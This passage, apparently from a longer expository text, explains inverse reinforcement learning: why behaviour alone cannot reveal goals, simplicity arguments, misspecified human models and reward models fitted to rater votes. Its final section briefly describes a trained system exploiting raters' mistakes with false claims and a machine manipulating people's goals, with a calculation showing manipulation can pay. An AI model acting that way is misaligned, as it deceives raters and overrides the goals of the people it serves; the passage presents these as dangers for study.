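Experimenters could distinguish error from a taste for mixing more directly by offering to lock in a person's answer. In the example with a value gap of 2, someone who makes random errors should pay up to 0.24 to get A every time, while someone who likes mixing should pay up to 0.13 to avoid being locked in. Someone whose tastes change would also pay up to 0.13 to keep choosing, so the experimenter would need to offer the machine as well. The person who likes mixing would accept it as a substitute for choosing freely, but the person with changing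 tastes would not.

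## Recovering the goals of an agent whose rationality is unknown

Someone who pays to lock in an answer seems to regard their other answers as mistakes, but this inference assumes that they spend their money sensibly. Every experiment so far has relied on a similar assumption, such as that people apply Bayes' rule or choose better options more often. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what behaviour can reveal about an agent's goals if we assume nothing about its rationality.

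The question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour, much as inverse optimal control does. Armstrong and Mindermann divide the agent into two parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. The behaviour is a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation:

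p(R) = π

An observer sees an agent's policy π and wants to infer its reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations it has never faced, so the difficulty is not a shortage of data.

### Three readings of a cake eater

Suppose someone always takes cake over salad, but takes the salad if it comes with $10. Here are three explanations:

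| Reading | Value of cake, salad and $10 | How the person chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser who likes cake | 0.5, 0, 0.8 | Takes the option with the highest total | Bring cake and money |
| Minimiser who hates cake | −0.5, 0, −0.8 | Takes the option with the lowest total | Keep cake and money away |
| Creature of habit | 0, 0, 0 | Takes cake, unless the salad comes with money | Anything, since the person values nothing |

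In several earlier cases, a change in the reward separated two explanations. Here the $10 does not separate them, because the minimiser hates money too and the creature of habit has a rule for it. Another test would not help either, since we can adjust each explanation to fit whatever the person does.

For the general proof, we can define a planner for any policy π that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function therefore fits every behaviour under some planner.

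Requiring the planner to respond to rewards would not help, even though a planner that ignores its input may seem illegitimate. A planner could be perfectly rational for every reward function except R, and produce π only for R. The observer could never detect this, because paying the person changes their situation and not their reward function.

Not knowing how rational an agent is creates a worse ambiguity than the usual ones. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the order of a person's preferences unchanged. Watching an agent in many environments can resolve much of the remaining uncertainty if we know the agent is optimal, but may not help if we don't know how rational it is. Hahn and colleagues' 2025 identifiability theorem for perception avoids the problem by assuming that the observer uses Bayes' rule and minimises expected cost.

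A Bayesian researcher needs such an assumption just to start. The probability of the behaviour, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without a prior over planners, P(p), this probability is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

### How badly a helper could do

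Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the researcher wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a researcher who only wants a machine to imitate a person need not recover that person's true goals. All three readings of the cake eater predict the same choice at lunch, but a machine that tries to help the person will behave very differently under each.

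Regret is the usual measure of the damage. Let V_R(π) be the expected total reward, under the person's true reward function R, when a helper follows policy π. The regret is the best achievable expected total minus V_R(π). If the helper knows nothing about R, then for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

To see why, compare R with its negative, −R. The helper's regrets under the two add up to

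[max V_R − V_R(π)] + [V_R(π) − min V_R] = max V_R − min V_R

For the R that makes the right-hand side largest, that side equals the worst regret any policy could have. At least one of the two regrets on the left must therefore be at least half that large.

For example, a helper who has to serve either cake or salad can lose up to 2 units by serving the wrong one. Tossing a coin keeps the expected regret to at most 1, and no other policy can guarantee less. The theorem shows only that the person's behaviour cannot rule out a helper doing this badly, not that helpers usually will.

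Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result in 2017 for a machine that sees a corrupted version of its reward. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer thought that transferring the theorem to human preferences had taken little work, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists can always invent absurd theories that fit their data, and they usually reject them with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the minimiser and the creature of habit in this way. Their argument uses a standard measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

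We can turn the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function fitting the behaviour into a program for the behaviour itself by adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". The behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that explains it.

From the behaviour, we can build three degenerate pairs with a few more instructions:

- The planner always follows π, and every reward is zero. This is the creature of habit.
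- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. This is the maximiser.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. This is the minimiser.

All three are therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation, but none is useful to a helper. The second, for example, implies that someone who gets drunk and knocks over a friend's dresser wanted to knock it over.

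A similar trick reverses any explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If the true explanation of someone's behaviour is that they pursue their goals imperfectly, another explanation is that they have exactly the opposite goals and are trying, imperfectly, to fail at them. This second explanation is almost as short as the first because it adds only a couple of minus signs.

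An explanation that is "almost as short" can still be much less probable. A common form of the razor halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of program, so an explanation 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely, and one 100 bits longer about 10^30 times less likely. The degenerate pairs therefore have the higher prior probability only if the explanation we would consider reasonable is longer than they are.

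Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this for three reasons. First, a reasonable explanation has to specify how large each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, it depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. Third, people have long tried and failed to find a simple recipe for inferring goals from behaviour.

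The argument also depends on the programming language. We could design one in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is extremely long. Switching between two languages changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but some pairs of languages make this amount as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions above are short. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the results were hard to interpret because the submitted version set no upper limit on the constants involved, but still expected the central claim to hold.

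### Objections and replies

The complexity of a reasonable explanation does not by itself count against it, because any program that reproduces human behaviour will be long. Perhaps the shortest such program simulates a person with goals and biases we would recognise. An explanation that treats the person as a creature of habit would then have to include that whole program, so it would be slightly longer.

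Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a reasonable explanation contains extra information, because it also identifies which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. The degenerate pairs contain no useful information about this, since the first two imply that the person never makes a mistake and the third implies that every action is equally bad. But if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the person's goals and biases, including this information adds almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume much of what they need to prove.

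Another objection is that the argument would undermine physics too, since we could describe the universe as starting out empty, with a single law listing everything that ever happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, responds with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could count against the angels, but this hardly matters, because engineers could use either theory. It does matter for preferences, because a machine acts on the part of the theory that evidence cannot test.

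Commenters on the post discuss someone who drinks coffee every morning. This person may want the coffee, or may wish they could wake up without it. A stranger theory is that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake, since people who do try it behave as though they want more. With a suitable model of human error, each theory fits what people do.

Other measures of simplicity do not clearly help. If we also count the time a program takes to run, the explanation that the agent acts from habit still counts as simple, because it only follows the policy. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a mixed explanation could meet this requirement by using habit in half of all situations and maximising in the other half.

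The reversed explanation, that the agent has the opposite goals and chooses the worst action for them, is the hardest to rule out. Even if the reasonable explanation is the shortest, the reversed one is only a few bits longer, and a language with a shorter word for "lowest" than for "highest" might change their order. Simplicity gives us no good reason to trust a ranking that depends on the choice of language.

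People nevertheless infer one another's goals every day, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. We also need these assumptions to interpret what someone says they want, because their answer is itself behaviour. If a smoker says they want to quit but keeps smoking, we have to decide which behaviour better reflects their goals.

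Looking inside the agent may help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but a programmer who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. If Alice were human, the programmer would first have to know what each part of her brain represents.

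### Three ways to assume more

The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, which applies the softmax choice rule to the long-term value of each action. This assumption rules out agents that minimise their reward or act from habit, so an observer who uses it concludes that someone who eats cake likes cake. But it treats all mistakes as random, even though many are not.

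Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long work will take, but a model of noisy rationality cannot represent this tendency. Assuming the wrong bias may be no better. A machine that assumes people overvalue immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

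Researchers can instead specify the biases they expect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward delayed by d is divided by 1 + k·d. A person who discounts this way may change their mind as a temptation gets closer. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 8. The café is two minutes beyond the doughnut shop, and k is 1 per minute. Ten minutes from the shop, the meal is worth 8/13, or 0.62, and the doughnut 5/11, or 0.45, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 5 and the meal only 2.7, so the person buys the doughnut.

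Evans and colleagues' model infers preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one example, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The fuller model gave only a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, though this rises if the researcher's prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

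The researchers also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain similar walks through the town. People rated temptation the best explanation when the walker stopped for a doughnut, and avoiding temptation the best when the walker took a detour. The model therefore captures how people interpret one another. This does not prove the interpretation right, because the model may be built on the same normative assumptions that people make.

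A specified list of biases will miss any that researchers have not thought of. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. In one version, they trained a neural network to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour on tasks with known rewards. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour in new tasks. The known rewards rule out the reversed explanation. For example, if we already know that someone likes cake and we see them take it, we can reject the explanation that they dislike cake and are minimising their reward.

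Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a worse planner than an exact calculation, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. That result reflects the limits of 2019 networks more than what is possible now. By 2024, Straub and colleagues' network could match an exact formula, although they trained it on specified cost functions rather than on human behaviour.

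The method would still need known rewards even with better networks. In the pointing experiments, the researchers set the rewards by scoring each touch in points, but they still had to assume that people cared about the points. The method also assumes that people plan the same way in the new tasks, which Shah and colleagues consider reasonable only for variations of the same task.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

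No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model produces a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a wrong softmax temperature does no harm, because it only rescales the rewards and leaves their ranking of policies unchanged.

Other errors, such as assuming the wrong discount rate, can be much worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5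 from the true one.

For example, suppose a walker can go straight home, which is worth 1, or go by way of a café, which gives no reward on the first leg and 2 on the second. The walker multiplies the second reward by 0.90 because it comes later, so the café route is worth 1.8 and the walker takes it. A researcher who thinks the multiplier is 0.91 could explain the same behaviour with a reward of −89.2 on the first leg and 100 on the second, since −89.2 + 0.91 × 100 is also 1.8. But with the correct multiplier, those rewards make the café route worth only 0.8, so a helper who used them with that multiplier would send the walker straight home.

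The example depends on two enormous rewards that almost cancel. If we know that every reward is between −10 and 10, the error in the multiplier can change the value of the café route by at most 0.1, and the helper will still choose correctly. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward is among those that remain.

They prove a similar result for mistakes about how the world responds to actions. Suppose a walker on slippery ground tries to go right, and is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The reward might be 1 for each of these moves, or −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The average is 1 either way, so the walker behaves the same. On firm ground, where the walker never slips, going right would earn 1 under the first reward and lose 1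 under the second. A researcher who wrongly believes that the ground is firm could therefore get the walker's goal backwards.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found that, in the worst case, a tiny bias affecting exactly the actions in the data set leads to a huge error in the inferred reward. But they proved that if the probabilities of people's actions change smoothly enough with the reward (a condition called strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the difference between the assumed and the actual behaviour.

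The researchers tested this with real behaviour by having ten people land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect pilot, and its estimate of the goal steadily improved as they made it more like the real players.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the landing game, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, so no large rewards could cancel each other. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in more and more of the players' actual behaviour. In practice, correcting one bias but leaving another that had been offsetting it could make the estimate worse.

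When inferring a person's goals, knowing which bias they have may matter more than knowing whether they have one. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, compared several kinds of simulated irrationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inferences far more than differences between the kinds of irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted agent took a nearby reward because it could not see a better one further away. Under the standard assumption of noisy rationality, this choice implied that the distant reward could not be much better.

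With the right model, mistakes can be informative, because under the softmax rule their frequency depends on how strong a preference is relative to the noise.

The researcher can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen, which is the subject of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. If the salad had sold out and the researcher didn't know, a salad lover who took cake would look like a cake lover.

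### Split votes in the training of AI systems

Developers of AI systems often train them on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the system to give answers with high rewards. To fit the reward model, they commonly assume that raters follow the two-option softmax rule, with the difference between the two answers' rewards as the value gap and the temperature fixed at 1. This is an assumption about the planner, and in its simplest form it treats all the raters as one noisy person.

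Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose answer A. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, whatever the reason for the split. In this table, four made-up groups produce the same vote:

| Why the vote splits 70 to 30 | Same rater gives the same answer twice | Two different raters agree | Vote for A after everyone hears of a factual error in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer A but slip 30% of the time | 58% | 58% | 70% |
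| 40% always choose A, the rest guess | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 70% want a short answer (A), 30% a thorough one (B) | 100% | 58% | 70% |
| All prefer A if they notice the error, but 30% miss it | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the first three groups already knew about the error. Raters agree 58 per cent of the time in every row, so collecting one vote each from more people would not distinguish the explanations. Asking the same people again would reveal slips and guesses, as it did with the tilted patterns.

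Repeated ratings cannot distinguish a real disagreement from a mistake that people make consistently. To do that, the developers have to change what the raters know and decide which changes of mind count as corrections. Telling raters about a factual error seems uncontroversial, but telling them to prefer thorough answers would build the developers' values into the data.

Treating a disagreement as noise can also favour the wrong answer. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A by 1 unit and 30 per cent prefer B by 4, and everyone follows the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. A gets about 52 per cent of the votes, so the reward model scores it slightly higher, although B is better by half a unit on average. The developers could not discover this from the votes even if they fitted each group separately, because under the softmax rule raters who care more and raters who are less noisy produce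 the same votes.

A system trained on votes may also learn to win them by exploiting the raters' mistakes, for example with false claims that few people check. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related danger, in which a machine changes what people do and then treats the new behaviour as evidence of what they want. Manipulation can have the higher expected value even if the machine gives this evidence little weight. Suppose the machine can achieve at most 5 units of value for someone's present goals. If it instead gives them a new goal that is easy to satisfy, it can achieve 100 units for that goal and still 1 unit for the original ones. With a 5 per cent chance that the new goal is genuine, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95, which is more than the 5 units available by leaving the person alone.

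Even if raters were careful and their errors were modelled well, some people would still want short answers and others thorough ones. The developers could follow the majority, try to weigh how much each group cares, or train the system to answer the two groups differently. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.
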